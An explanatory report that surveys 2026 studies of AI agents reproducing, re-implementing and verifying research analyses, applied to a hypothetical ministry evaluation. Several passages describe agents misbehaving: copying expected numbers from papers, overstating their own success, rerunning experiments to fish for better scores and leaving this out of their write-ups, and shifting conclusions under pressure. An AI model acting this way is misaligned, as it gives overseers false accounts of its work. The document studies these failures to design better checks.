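General coding agents can do similar work without a purpose-built system. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on the data and code from 54 papers, with 221 results to reproduce. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93 percent of the results right, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62 percent. Claude Code got every result right in 78 percent of the papers, and Codex did so in 36 percent. Codex often failed because of missing packages and file paths from the author's computer, which Claude Code fixed every time. Both models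 are now several versions old.

These percentages measure the agents' skill, not how reproducible social science is. Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that were identical in three manual runs, plus ten that nobody could reproduce because data or code were missing.

Both agents recognised all ten impossible tasks when they had only the data and code. When the researchers also supplied the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63 percent and Codex's to 90 percent. The agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the analysis could not run. On the other tasks the paper helped a little, mainly by showing Codex how the files fitted together. The ministry should therefore give a checking agent the description of the method but withhold the 4 percent figure.

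An earlier benchmark by Hu and colleagues, which set a different task, shows that agents struggled with such work until recently. The agents had to read a paper, examine its data and code, and rate its reproducibility from 1 (the main findings cannot be reproduced) to 4 (fully reproducible). The best of three existing agents gave the correct rating for 21.4 percent of 112 papers, which is worse than guessing at random. The researchers' own REPRO-Agent reached 36.6 percent. Since the correct rating was 4 for 48 of the papers, always answering 4 would have scored 43 percent. An agent could also guess the correct rating without running anything, so *PaperRepro* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, separately measures whether a system runs the code successfully.

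### Writing the code again from the description

*Read the Paper, Write the Code*, by Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, tested whether agents could re-implement an analysis. It used 48 social science papers that human checkers had already reproduced in full. A language model extracted a description of each paper's methods and blanked out the numbers in its tables. An agent then received the description, the empty tables and the original data, and wrote a program to fill in each table.

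The researchers did not let the agents see the paper, its results or its code. In early trials, agents that could see the results had often copied them. The researchers therefore searched each agent's logs for forbidden files and web addresses, and checked whether the agent had typed in numbers instead of calculating them.

For the three best agents, the new coefficients had the same sign as the originals more than 85 percent of the time. More than 70 percent fell within the original's 95 percent confidence interval, the usual statistical margin of error. The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in the open-source program OpenCode, used many more tokens than the others, which made it slower and more expensive.

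Falling within the confidence interval is a generous standard. Suppose the ministry's estimate is 4.0 percent with a standard error of 1.2, and a second program gives 2.5. The interval is

4.0 ± 1.96 × 1.2, or about 1.6 to 6.4

so 2.5 would count as agreement. But a confidence interval allows for chance differences between samples, and here both programs used the same payroll file. Chance in the sampling cannot explain the gap, so the two programs must have done something different. Kohler and colleagues also grade each number by its percentage difference from the original, which is stricter. An A requires a difference of no more than 2 percent, and 2.5 would get a C.

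According to the researchers' analysis, most of the errors arose because the papers did not describe their methods fully, and fewer arose because the agents misread or ignored the descriptions. Language models made these diagnoses, so the exact split is uncertain. A failed re-implementation can be valuable even when the original number is right, because it can reveal that the ministry's report leaves out a step that affects the result.

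*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) tested a different approach on one paper, a 1996 study of which kinds of music Americans dislike. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote code to analyse the original survey data, compared the output with the published tables and revised the code, up to 100 times for each table. The model also scored each attempt out of 100, and the highest scores it gave were 74, 63 and 85 for the three tables and 95 for the one figure.

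All this cost about $55. Two students on the research team, working without AI, needed about 45 hours for the same job, which comes to $2,925 at Hall's rate of $65 an hour. Neither matched the paper exactly, and the researchers judged the results comparable.

This cost comparison is encouraging, but the method provides weaker evidence than a blind re-implementation. A system that has access to the target result and keeps revising its analysis can reach the right number with the wrong method, and the students reported that they were also tempted to force a fit. The original paper never explained how it identified Hispanic respondents, which made the analysis harder to reproduce. An early attempt coded 93 percent of the sample as missing on that variable, which left 37 people in one analysis instead of 756. Even the best attempt gave the variable's coefficient the opposite sign in that analysis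 (0.034 instead of −0.029).

### Claims about machine learning

Machine-learning results can cost more to repeat, because the checker may have to train a model first. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. For each paper, they set in advance one result to reproduce, an acceptable margin and a computing budget. Four agents tried every paper once.

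| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the code | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Data, but no code | Write the code from the paper | 5 of 33 (15%) |

The average attempt cost $12.21, but because most attempts failed, the cost per confirmed reproduction was $66. More computing power would probably not have helped much, since the failed attempts used only 29 percent of their budgets on average. The agents' most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to rebuild a method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures.

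The agents' reports of their own success were unreliable, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. They reported 128 successes in total, while a separate model that inspected the logs and outputs confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 and had 10 confirmed, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 and had 27 confirmed.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so these rates probably understate what the strongest agents can do. In another 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but its result fell outside the margin. The researchers cannot tell how many of these results were due to agents' mistakes rather than different seeds or hardware, because nobody repeated the experiments on the same machines. A ministry that sets a tolerance for a computing-heavy analysis would face the same problem, but it could run the original code several times with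 different seeds to see how much the result varies.

### Testing a finding on new data

Finding suitable data may be the hardest step in replication. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 19 studies from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tried to replicate. The agents had to extract the original claim, search the web for new data, plan and run the test, and decide whether the finding held up.

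OpenAI's GPT-5 found at least one of the required data sources for 12 of the 19 studies, but every source for only three. The benchmark then supplied the data so that a failed search did not end the test. Given the data and existing code, GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team in 15 of 19 cases. It agreed with them less often when it had to write the code itself.

GPT-5's 15 matches are only one more than a program would have got by always giving the more common verdict, assuming the 19 findings split 14 to 5. The paper gives inconsistent counts of how many held up, but GPT-5's other scores fit that split. GPT-5 did get all five of the less common cases right, which such a program would have missed. Newer models may do much better, but 19 studies are too few to measure modest improvements.

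A ministry has an advantage over these agents because it often knows where to find new data. It could ask another region for its payroll records or wait for next year's. But the new data may not be comparable. If the other region defines a new hire differently, for example, that alone may explain a different result.

### Reproducing an answer without seeing it

Much government evidence doesn't come from a program that can be re-run. For example, an AI agent might read ten years of annual reports and conclude that a grant programme missed its targets because costs rose. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check this kind of analysis. The system produces tasks for training and testing AI agents in fields such as finance and law, and each task needs a reliable answer.

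One agent collects passages from the sources and writes an analysis. A second agent receives the question, the passages and a description of each required output, and produces those outputs without seeing the first agent's answers. A third agent compares the two analyses and traces every important difference to its cause. Because "agreement is not proof", it also goes back to the evidence and checks assumptions that both agents may have shared.

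One of the tasks concerned a bank whose reserve for bad loans rose by 33 percent in six months. Its total lending grew by 39 percent, so the reserve fell from 1.37 to 1.31 percent of loans. A careless analyst would see only the larger reserve and conclude that the loans had become riskier. A second agent may accept that conclusion if it reads it before looking at the evidence. It is more likely to notice the mistake if it has to calculate the ratio itself.

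The comparison exposed faults in 5.9 percent of the finance tasks and 16.2 percent of the law tasks, and the system then repaired them. Finance specialists later reviewed 186 finished tasks and found that 93.5 percent needed no substantial correction. The process included several other reviews, so that figure does not show how much the blind step contributed. The median task took 24.4 million tokens, about 20 times Hall's estimate for the voting study, although this total includes building the task as well as checking it.

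The second agent works only from the passages that the first one selected. If the first agent missed a report that contradicts its conclusion, the second will miss it too. Chen and colleagues include an earlier step that searches the sources for omissions, and a ministry would need one too.

### When the files are missing

All of these methods need something to run or read. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, tried to audit 188 machine-learning research projects done by AI agents. Each was supposed to include a report, code and results. The researchers could not reliably audit 92 of them, almost half. In 79 cases a dataset or model file was unavailable, in ten the code was missing, and in three there was no report.

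Shen and colleagues' auditing system uses separate labels for "blocked" and "mismatched" results, because missing files do not show that a result is wrong. In one project, the reported image-quality score was 32.24, but the system could get only 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, probably saved by mistake. The system labelled the result as blocked because it could not run the full method.

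Re-running the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 of the 96 complete projects, but in eight of those 33 the code did not do what the report described. Another project in the sample credited its improvement to one statistical technique, but its code used a different one.

To catch such cases, the auditing system also compares the report with the code before running anything. It found 23 of the 28 projects that had a mismatch (82 percent) and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 that did not (24 percent). This check would be useful for choosing which code a specialist should read, but it makes too many errors to be the only basis for rejecting a report.

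### A proposal to check papers as they appear

Brodeur and Barbarioli, in *The Replication Engine*, propose a public system that would automatically check the computations in scientific papers when authors submit them to a journal. It would use four agents:

- One extracts the results from the paper.
- Another runs the authors' code and compares its output with those results.
- Another looks for coding errors and irregularities in the data.
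- The last tests whether the main results survive reasonable changes to the method.

The system would then give each part of the analysis a green, amber or red badge. Green means full agreement, amber means minor differences, and red means a blocking error or a gap that nobody can repair. Editors and authors would see the badges first, and readers would see them if the journal published the paper.

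The pilot would cost $10 million over three years, made up of $3 million a year from the US National Science Foundation and a total of $1 million in cloud computing credits. It would start with 2,500 papers and 50 journals in the first year and reach 15,000 papers by the third. In years 4 to 10, publishers, universities and foreign partners would take over most of the costs. Federal science agencies would accept the badges in grant reports from the second year and require them from the third.

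If 15,000 is the total for the pilot, the budget is about $670 per paper, including development. That looks like enough to run the code, given Xu and Yang's ten-minute runs and RECLAIM's cost of $12.21 per attempt. Checking at submission would also avoid the main cause of failure in Xu and Yang's sample, because a journal can refuse to publish until the authors provide their files.

The evidence for the error-finding agent is much weaker. Kubota and colleagues cite an experiment led by Brodeur that compared teams working without AI, teams assisted by AI and teams led by AI. The AI-led teams were substantially worse at finding coding and data errors. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap, but false alarms could still overwhelm the staff. Hu and colleagues cite a mass reproduction of economics and political science papers that found coding errors in a quarter of them. If that held for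 the pilot's first 2,500 papers, 625 would contain errors. A checker with the same recall and false alarm rate as Shen and colleagues' system would flag about 510 of these, along with about 440 sound papers.

If a person needed one working day to investigate each flag, the 950 flags would cost about $500,000 at $65 an hour, or a sixth of the annual budget. Under the proposal, volunteer graduate students would do the quality control, which seems optimistic for 950 days of work. This estimate is rough because Shen and colleagues' error rates come from a different kind of code, but it shows why the pilot should measure false alarms before any agency makes grants depend on a badge.

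The badges also need a fourth colour for work that nobody could check. Under the proposed definitions, a sound study of confidential tax records could get a red badge because no outsider can re-run its analysis.

Brodeur and Barbarioli later addressed some of these concerns in *The Shifting Production Function*. They acknowledge the problem of restricted data and ask who should decide which changes to a method are reasonable. They also recommend a smaller trial with two or three social science journals to measure accuracy, false positives and cost per paper. That is a better first step than a trial with 50 journals across all fields. A ministry could run a similar trial on its contractors' reports, since it can make payment conditional on receiving the files.

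### What re-running cannot show

Re-running faulty code reproduces its errors, whatever computer it runs on. Hu and colleagues describe a published study whose code assigned the same value to people recorded as white and people recorded as "other". Re-running that code would have reproduced the published numbers. The people who checked the study found and corrected the mistake, which changed the main findings significantly.

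Errors like this can influence policy. Kubota and colleagues give the example of a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that linked public debt above 90 percent of GDP to much slower growth. Politicians and economists cited it widely in debates about austerity. A graduate student and his colleagues later showed that the result depended on a spreadsheet error, the exclusion of some available data and an unusual way of weighting countries. Re-running the original spreadsheet would not have revealed these problems, because it would have produced the same figure.

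Re-implementation is more likely to expose such errors, but only if the second programmer makes different choices. If the ministry's report itself defines every new contract as a new hire, a second program will repeat the mistake. Two agents may also misread an ambiguous description in the same way.

A useful experiment would plant known errors in finished government analyses, such as double-counted workers, a dropped region or a wrong date range. Researchers could then measure how many errors each checking method finds and the cost per error found. The methods should include re-running the code, having an agent read it, and blind re-implementation by one or several agents. The results would show when a cheaper check is enough and when re-implementation is worth the cost.

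Restricted data are a harder problem. In Xu and Yang's sample, they became the main remaining obstacle once journals required authors to deposit their files. The problem is probably worse for government evidence, because payroll, tax and health records identify people. The ministry could publish its code with a synthetic payroll file, which would contain invented records with the same columns and similar patterns. Outsiders could then check that the code runs, read it for mistakes and write a second program.

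None of that would confirm the 4 percent figure, which depends on the real records. Someone with secure access would have to run both programs on the real file and report the results. Outsiders would still have to trust that this person used the right file and the published code, and reported every run.

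## Testing the conclusion and looking for what was left out

Suppose the labour ministry's report has passed every check so far. Its sources exist and support the claims, each number traces to a logged run, and a second programmer gets the same results from the payroll file. The report can still mislead the minister, because the agent reported only the most favourable of its twelve comparisons and left out the two critical evaluations from neighbouring countries. A checker who works through the report's claims one by one will find neither problem.

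### How selection produces findings

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. When there is no real effect, a sound test still gives such a result 5 percent of the time. In *k* independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95^*k*

The chance is 64 percent (1 − 0.36) for 20 tests and 46 percent for 12. The ministry's twelve comparisons use the same payroll file, so they are not independent. This probably makes the chance lower than 46 percent, but it is still higher than the 5 percent a reader would assume.

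A reader who knows the agent ran 20 tests can correct for them, for example by requiring a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. If the report mentions only one test, the reader has no reason to make a correction. The record of runs therefore has to include the ones the agent discarded.

Selection also exaggerates the size of effects. If repeated runs of an experiment vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true score.

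*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on InnovationEval, a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each of computing on AI chips to invent a better way of training language models. When they made little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that a useless method would look good by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention its reruns at all.

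The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, but Owen and Bye leave open how much of the behaviour was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. Two projects on one task cannot show how common the behaviour is. The researchers could establish what had happened only because they had the transcripts, which a ministry does not get when a contractor delivers a finished PDF.

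### Agents pressed towards a result

A ministry that has already announced an extension of the subsidy would prefer a positive evaluation, and its staff may let the agent know. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested how much such hints matter. They gave AI analysts three datasets, each with a hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. One hypothesis was that soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The 4,946 runs used different models and instructions, and the instructions ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging a search for supporting results.

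The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging instructions than with the sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. A separate AI auditor read the logs and rejected a third of all runs, including 57 percent of those with the strongest encouragement. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it, because many of the remaining analyses were acceptable when judged one at a time.

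Pressure can also change an agent's conclusion while barely changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. When asked for supporting results, Claude Code judged the hypothesis supported in 90 percent of its runs, up from 10 percent. Its estimates hardly changed, but it had dropped the rule for turning them into a verdict.

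The ministry can easily prevent this failure by writing a decision rule before the agent sees the data and having a program apply it. For example, a hypothesis might count as supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant.

Verification should not rely on the agent to refuse to search for significant results. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. When the researchers presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried many versions of the analysis. The results were more inflated where the study design left more choices open, and an evaluation of firms that chose to apply for a subsidy leaves many choices open.

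### Reporting the whole spread

One remedy is a multiverse analysis, which means running all the defensible analyses and reporting how much the results vary. This used to take too much labor to do routinely. One finance project that compared 164 teams needed 343 researchers and about 27 person-years of work.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated that project's design with 150 Claude agents for $1,558. The agents tested six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one stock market fund. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6 percent. This choice accounted for 95 percent of the variation among their answers. Averaging the two groups' results would not help a reader, who needs to know which choice the answer depends on.

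Letting the agents review one another's work left the spread almost unchanged. Showing them the five top-rated reports made them switch methods, though without any analytical reason. When measuring trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars changed to shares, and 68 percent of those that had used shares changed to dollars. A ministry that wants to learn from agreement among agents should therefore keep them apart until they finish.

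Most of the 150 agents repeated one another's analyses, so Gao and Xiao designed a cheaper procedure for testing a published study:

1. An agent reproduces the study's main result.
2. Another lists the choices that the analysts faced and the options for each, usually between 138 and 266 options in total.
3. A third rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid, and chooses the significance test before any new estimate exists.
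4. A program combines the valid options for the four to eight most important choices and runs them all.
5. A separate agent checks the code and can stop the process until somebody fixes it.

They applied it to ten papers from a management journal, at $28 to $96 per paper. For each paper, they counted how many analyses found an effect in the published direction and how many of those were significant. Five of the papers show how much the results of such tests can vary.

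| Paper | Published direction | Also significant | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, main result | 100% | 67% | It held in every version with the authors' preferred formula |
| A | 100% | 30% | Significance depended on how the authors defined the outcome |
| C | 95% | 3% | The authors overstated how many independent cases they had |
| E | 22% | 0% | The comparison group included cases that had already had the treatment |
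| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all the significant versions also showed an "effect" before the treatment |

Five of the ten papers stated that a particular choice or diagnostic was unproblematic, but their own data did not support this. Gao and Xiao did not select the ten papers at random, and they chose three of them while still building the system, so these results are weak evidence about the journal as a whole.

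Paper J shows why the percentages need careful interpretation. Almost half of its analyses supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also showed an effect before the treatment happened, so they were probably measuring some other difference between the groups.

The percentages also depend on how many versions of each analysis the list contains. Suppose the subsidy looks effective in five of six comparisons with firms in the same region and in none of six comparisons with firms in the same industry, for a total of 5 of 12, or 42 percent. Adding six near-copies of the regional comparisons with the same results raises the share to 10 of 18, or 56 percent, without adding any new information. A more useful summary would tell the minister that the effect appears only in comparisons within a region and explain why the two groups of firms might differ.

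### Who decides what is defensible

In Gao and Xiao's procedure, an agent judges whether each option has a theoretical justification, is statistically valid and adds something that the other options do not. Of 1,857 options, it rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The options it rated invalid included the main choice used in three of the papers.

The results can depend on which model is used. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole procedure without access to the first results, its ratings matched the first model's on 66 percent of the options that both had listed, and it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one paper, the share of significant results was either zero or 38 percent, depending on which significance test the model rated as appropriate. For another, the share was 10 or 46 percent, depending on the model, because GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed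 a correction for trends that had begun before the treatment.

An option that no agent proposes gets no rating. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a fixed list of analytic choices missed about a third of 1,120 items recovered from agents' analyses, and in one example a choice missing from the list changed the conclusion. Some choices also go unnoticed because they seem routine. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that programs written by language models broke ties differently when sorting records, so they differed in which record they treated as a person's first. In the payroll file, that could change which job counts as a worker's first.

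So the contractor should not draw up the list alone. The ministry could ask several specialists, including critics of the subsidy, to nominate analyses before anyone sees the results, and publish its reasons for rejecting any of them. Five specialists working two hours each at $65 an hour would cost $650. That is more than ten times the $56 Gao and Xiao spent on computing for the median paper, but human knowledge of the policy is most useful in choosing the analyses.

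It is still unclear how well agents handle such choices in general. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) announces a robustness benchmark that will test whether agents choose among justifiable analyses in a consistent, justified and transparent way. The team, which also built ReplicatorBench, was still developing the benchmark in June 2026 and had no results to report.

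### Asking agents to refute the claim

A multiverse analysis varies the method to see how the result changes. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that agents should go further and look for the test most likely to refute the claim.

Fa and Culjak argue that AI agents get more correction in software than in science. A programmer's agent can run its code against tests, and each failure rules something out. An agent that analyses a fixed dataset has no such check. With every new method it tries, it can find another plausible story, and the analyses that would have refuted that story never get run. Researchers used to have an excuse for not seriously trying to refute their results, because it took time that they could spend on the next paper. If an agent can produce an analysis with almost no effort, it can attempt a refutation just as easily.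 Fa and Culjak conclude that a result is incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to falsify it.

In a demonstration of how easily agents produce rival findings, two agents analysed the same US health survey. One had to show that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to show no link. Both could use only defensible methods. The first found that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second found practically no change (p = 0.855).

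These findings conflict less than they appear to. The second agent gave its estimate per nanomole. Per 10 nanomoles, it is +0.005, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's −0.045. The second analysis was therefore too imprecise to contradict the first. The first agent's effect is also tiny on the questionnaire's 27-point scale. A competent refuter should have noticed both points, but the example still shows that agents can deliver opposite headline findings on request.

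The basic argument about cost is sound, though a record of failed refutations can be worth very little. Treat the refutation attempt as a verifier that breaks a share *r* of false claims and wrongly breaks a share *f* of true ones. If a claim survives,

odds that it is true afterwards = odds before × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *r*)

If a claim has even odds of being true, and a test breaks 80 percent of false claims and 5 percent of true ones, surviving the test raises the probability that the claim is true from 50 to 83 percent. If the test breaks only 10 percent of false claims and still breaks 5 percent of true ones, the probability rises only to 51 percent. An agent could make the record look thorough by attaching fifty of these weaker tests, but if they all miss the same false claims, together they provide no more evidence than one.

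A strong test often looks for an effect where there cannot be one. In one of the ten management papers, the treatment was assigned at random, so Gao and Xiao's system could redraw the assignment with no effect built in. The paper's method still produced, on average, about four-fifths of the published effect. The ministry could apply its comparison to the year before the subsidy began. If subsidised firms were already hiring more young workers then, the 4 percent is at least partly a difference between the firms. Dropping one small firm from the data would be a weak test, because it would almost never change the result.

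Fa and Culjak suggest that the agent that wrote the analysis should also act as its critic. One objection is that it will repeat its own mistakes, and a copy of the same model might too. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated a trend in the same basic way, and none tried the approach that 58 percent of the human teams had used, although the wording of the task may have contributed. Separate reviewers still caught real errors in their system, recording five serious enough to block the results and about 40 other major ones, including an invalid procedure labelled as a randomisation test. An AI critic can therefore be useful even though shared blind spots limit what it can find.

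An agent told to refute a claim can also cast doubt on a sound one. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of study results and varied the instructions, collecting 480 answers. With neutral instructions, the model never misreported a summary that showed a clear, real effect. When told to be "as brutally critical as possible" and to look only for weaknesses, it wrongly cast doubt on the same effect in 97 percent of its answers. This is close to a worst case, because the model had no data to test and another language model judged the answers. Still, it suggests that an official should give little weight to objections that an agent has written down but not tested. An attempt to refute a claim should count when the agent says in advance which result would refute it and then runs the test.

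These attempts to refute the claim must also be logged automatically. Otherwise an agent could run twelve tests and report only the ones the claim passed, just as it could run twelve comparisons and report only one.

Reanalysis can test a conclusion only against data that already exist. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a system that designs a series of tests to disprove a hypothesis. It performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time, but it works only on existing databases. Fa and Culjak argue that without experiments, agents' findings in empirical science should remain hypotheses. A ministry cannot always follow that advice, because governments often have to decide before an experiment is possible. But it could extend the subsidy to a random half of the remaining regions first and compare them with the other half.

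### Estimating how many studies a search missed

Somebody has to search again to find the two missing evaluations from neighbouring countries, because neither a reanalysis of the payroll file nor NIST's completeness probe will reveal them.

Two separate searches can also provide an estimate of what both of them missed. If they are independent, then

estimated number of relevant studies = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

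Suppose the agent found 40 relevant studies, and a librarian, searching without seeing that list, found 30, including 24 that the agent had also found. The estimated total number of relevant studies is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50, so the agent missed about ten. The librarian found six of those, which leaves about four that neither found.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the two searches are independent. If both use the same index, they will tend to find the same easy studies and miss the same obscure ones. If they had 28 studies in common instead of 24, the estimate would fall to 43 and the search would look nearly complete. The second search should therefore use other indexes and languages, follow reference lists and include questions to specialists. It should also look specifically for contrary findings, such as evidence that subsidised firms replaced older workers.

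An agent may also find a relevant study and then wrongly discard it. Checking a random sample of the discarded documents gives an estimate of how often this happens. If the agent rejected 600 documents, and a person reads 100 of them and finds two that belong in the review, the best estimate is 12 wrongly rejected studies, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to about 40. At 12 minutes per document, reading the sample takes 20 hours and costs $1,300. The sample can't include studies that the search never retrieved, so a careful review needs both methods.

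RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) is a set of recommendations for people who conduct, fund and publish research reviews and for developers of the AI tools used in them. Cochrane and three other organisations that produce or support such reviews backed it in a joint statement in 2025. Under the guidance, a review's human authors remain responsible for it. They should use AI only where they can show that it does not undermine the review's rigour, and should report which tool and version they used, for which step, and what is known about its performance and limits. Developers should test their tools and publish the results. A ministry could apply the guidance by requiring contractors to hand over their search terms, the list of rejected documents and an estimate of how many studies they missed.

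Even a complete search can give a biased picture, because researchers and journals have already selected what to publish. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract data from about 100,000 political science articles. Fewer than 2 percent of those that used statistical methods reported only null findings in their abstracts. It is far more plausible that many null results go unpublished or unmentioned in abstracts than that political scientists hardly ever study an effect that turns out to be absent. An agent that summarises the abstracts it finds will therefore report that most policies have an effect. Ministries could counter this by registering every evaluation they commission and publishing the report whatever the result.

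### Causal and policy claims without an answer key

AI systems have become much better at finding errors that somebody has already identified and catalogued. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measures recall, the share of errors that such systems detect, in policy evaluation papers. In July 2026 a model reached 99 percent recall on cases with a single error. Eighteen months earlier, recall was around 30 percent.

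No dataset records whether the firms that applied for the subsidy would have hired more young people without it, so competent specialists can disagree after reading the same files. A benchmark that scored an agent against one specialist's opinion would measure only how closely the agent agreed with that specialist.

Researchers could use randomised trials to check some of the causal conclusions that agents draw. They could collect programmes that governments have tested in trials and give agents only data from people who took part by choice, or from regions that adopted the programme without a lottery. They would then compare each agent's conclusion, and its stated confidence, with the trial result. The trials would have to be unpublished or too recent to be in the models' training data. Such a test would show whether a multiverse analysis or a refuter improves causal conclusions. The results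 might not apply to large national programmes, because governments seldom randomise those.

The recommendation to extend the subsidy still could not be checked against a correct answer. Even if everyone accepted that the subsidy raised youth employment by 2.5 percent, they could disagree about whether that was worth €41 million, or whether jobs for young workers justify losses among older ones. A verifier can check that the report states these judgements openly and shows how the recommendation changes under different ones, but the choice between them belongs to the minister.

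## Using independent models as verifiers

Most of the checks described so far use a language model to compare a claim with a passage, read code or rate a choice of method. If that model makes the same mistakes as the agent that did the work, its approval is weak evidence that the work is correct. A second model's value as a verifier depends on what it can examine, how capable it is and how much its mistakes differ from the agent's.

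### Three designs

A verifier model receives a piece of work and instructions on what to judge. It returns a verdict or a score, often with reasons. The common designs differ in what the verifier can look at, as the labour ministry's report shows:

- A text judge reads the 30-page report and gives a verdict in one pass. It can notice if the summary gives 4 percent and a table gives 2.5. If the whole report uses the wrong run consistently, there is nothing to notice.
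- A file judge also gets the program, the results files and the logs, which it can read but not change. It can find that the 4 percent came from the seventh run, and it may spot the line that counts job changers as new hires.
- An evidence-gathering agent chooses what to look for and uses tools. It can make a small test file with one worker who changes firms, run the program on it and see whether the output shows a new hire.

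Access to the working files makes it much easier to tell sound work from flawed work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit of AI research systems in which accuracy was 53.7 percent from the manuscript alone and 81.5 percent with the working files. Half the work in the test set was flawed, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent.

In a larger comparison, *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent check the reported numbers and figure labels in 144 AI-generated papers against the papers' code, running the code where reading it wasn't enough. The agent confirmed half of the 6,978 claims, could not verify 28.8 percent and classed 21.2 percent as fabricated. "Fabricated" is a strong word for this last group, which includes any mismatch between a paper and its code or results, even a wrongly programmed formula. In most of these cases, the code did not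 carry out the experiment the paper described.

The sample included 54 submissions that AI reviewers had already assessed for Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author. The coding agent found 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 of them. The AI reviewers had raised concerns about 142 of these claims, or 13.8 percent. The problems they noticed were usually contradictions within the paper, and only 4.1 percent of the relevant reviews mentioned a mismatch with the code. One faulty program can produce dozens of wrong numbers, so the share of separate faults that the reviewers missed could be quite different from the share of claims they missed.

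Anthropic's Claude Code, the coding agent that produced the main results, raised 144 flags in 30 papers. Human experts confirmed 142 of them, a precision of 98.6 percent. Chen and colleagues did not measure recall, but their figures suggest an upper limit. OpenAI's Codex raised 337 flags in the same papers, and the experts confirmed 270. If both agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, the papers contained at least 270 fabricated claims and Claude Code found 142, a recall of at most 53 percent. The real share of fabricated claims would then be well above 21.2 percent.

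### A verifier that issues certificates

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, divide the work of an evidence-gathering verifier among six language model roles. The system receives the task, a log of the author's actions, the final answer, the files the author left behind and, if available, a record of the files from before the work began. It then follows these steps:

1. Extract: the first role breaks the work into claims and records which claims rest on which others. It does this before any check runs, so the results can't influence what gets checked.
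2. Set the checks: the second role lists what must hold for each claim to be true. For the final claim it sees only the task and the starting conditions, so the author cannot swap the goal for an easier one.
3. Attack the list: the third role looks for a case in which every check would pass although the claim is false, or a check would fail although the claim is true.
4. Propose: the fourth role picks a procedure for each check, such as a test, a calculation or a search.
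5. Run: the fifth role carries out the procedure and saves the evidence.
6. Review: the last role decides whether the evidence settles the matter, and can order another run.

An ordinary program then combines the results into one of five verdicts, from "verified" to "refuted". A check that crashes or can't run never counts as a pass. The system returns a certificate that lists the claims, the checks and the evidence, so an official can repeat any step.

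The main test used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer. Agents had attempted each task five times, and the verifier had to pick the best attempt. The choice mattered for the 36 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The system picked correctly for 30 of them. The same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, picked correctly for 24 when it scored only the text of the logs. Most of these text-only scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences decided its choices.

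This comparison may make the certificates look slightly better than they are. Sun and colleagues counted a pick as correct if a successful attempt tied for first place, and a five-verdict scale produces more ties than a decimal score.

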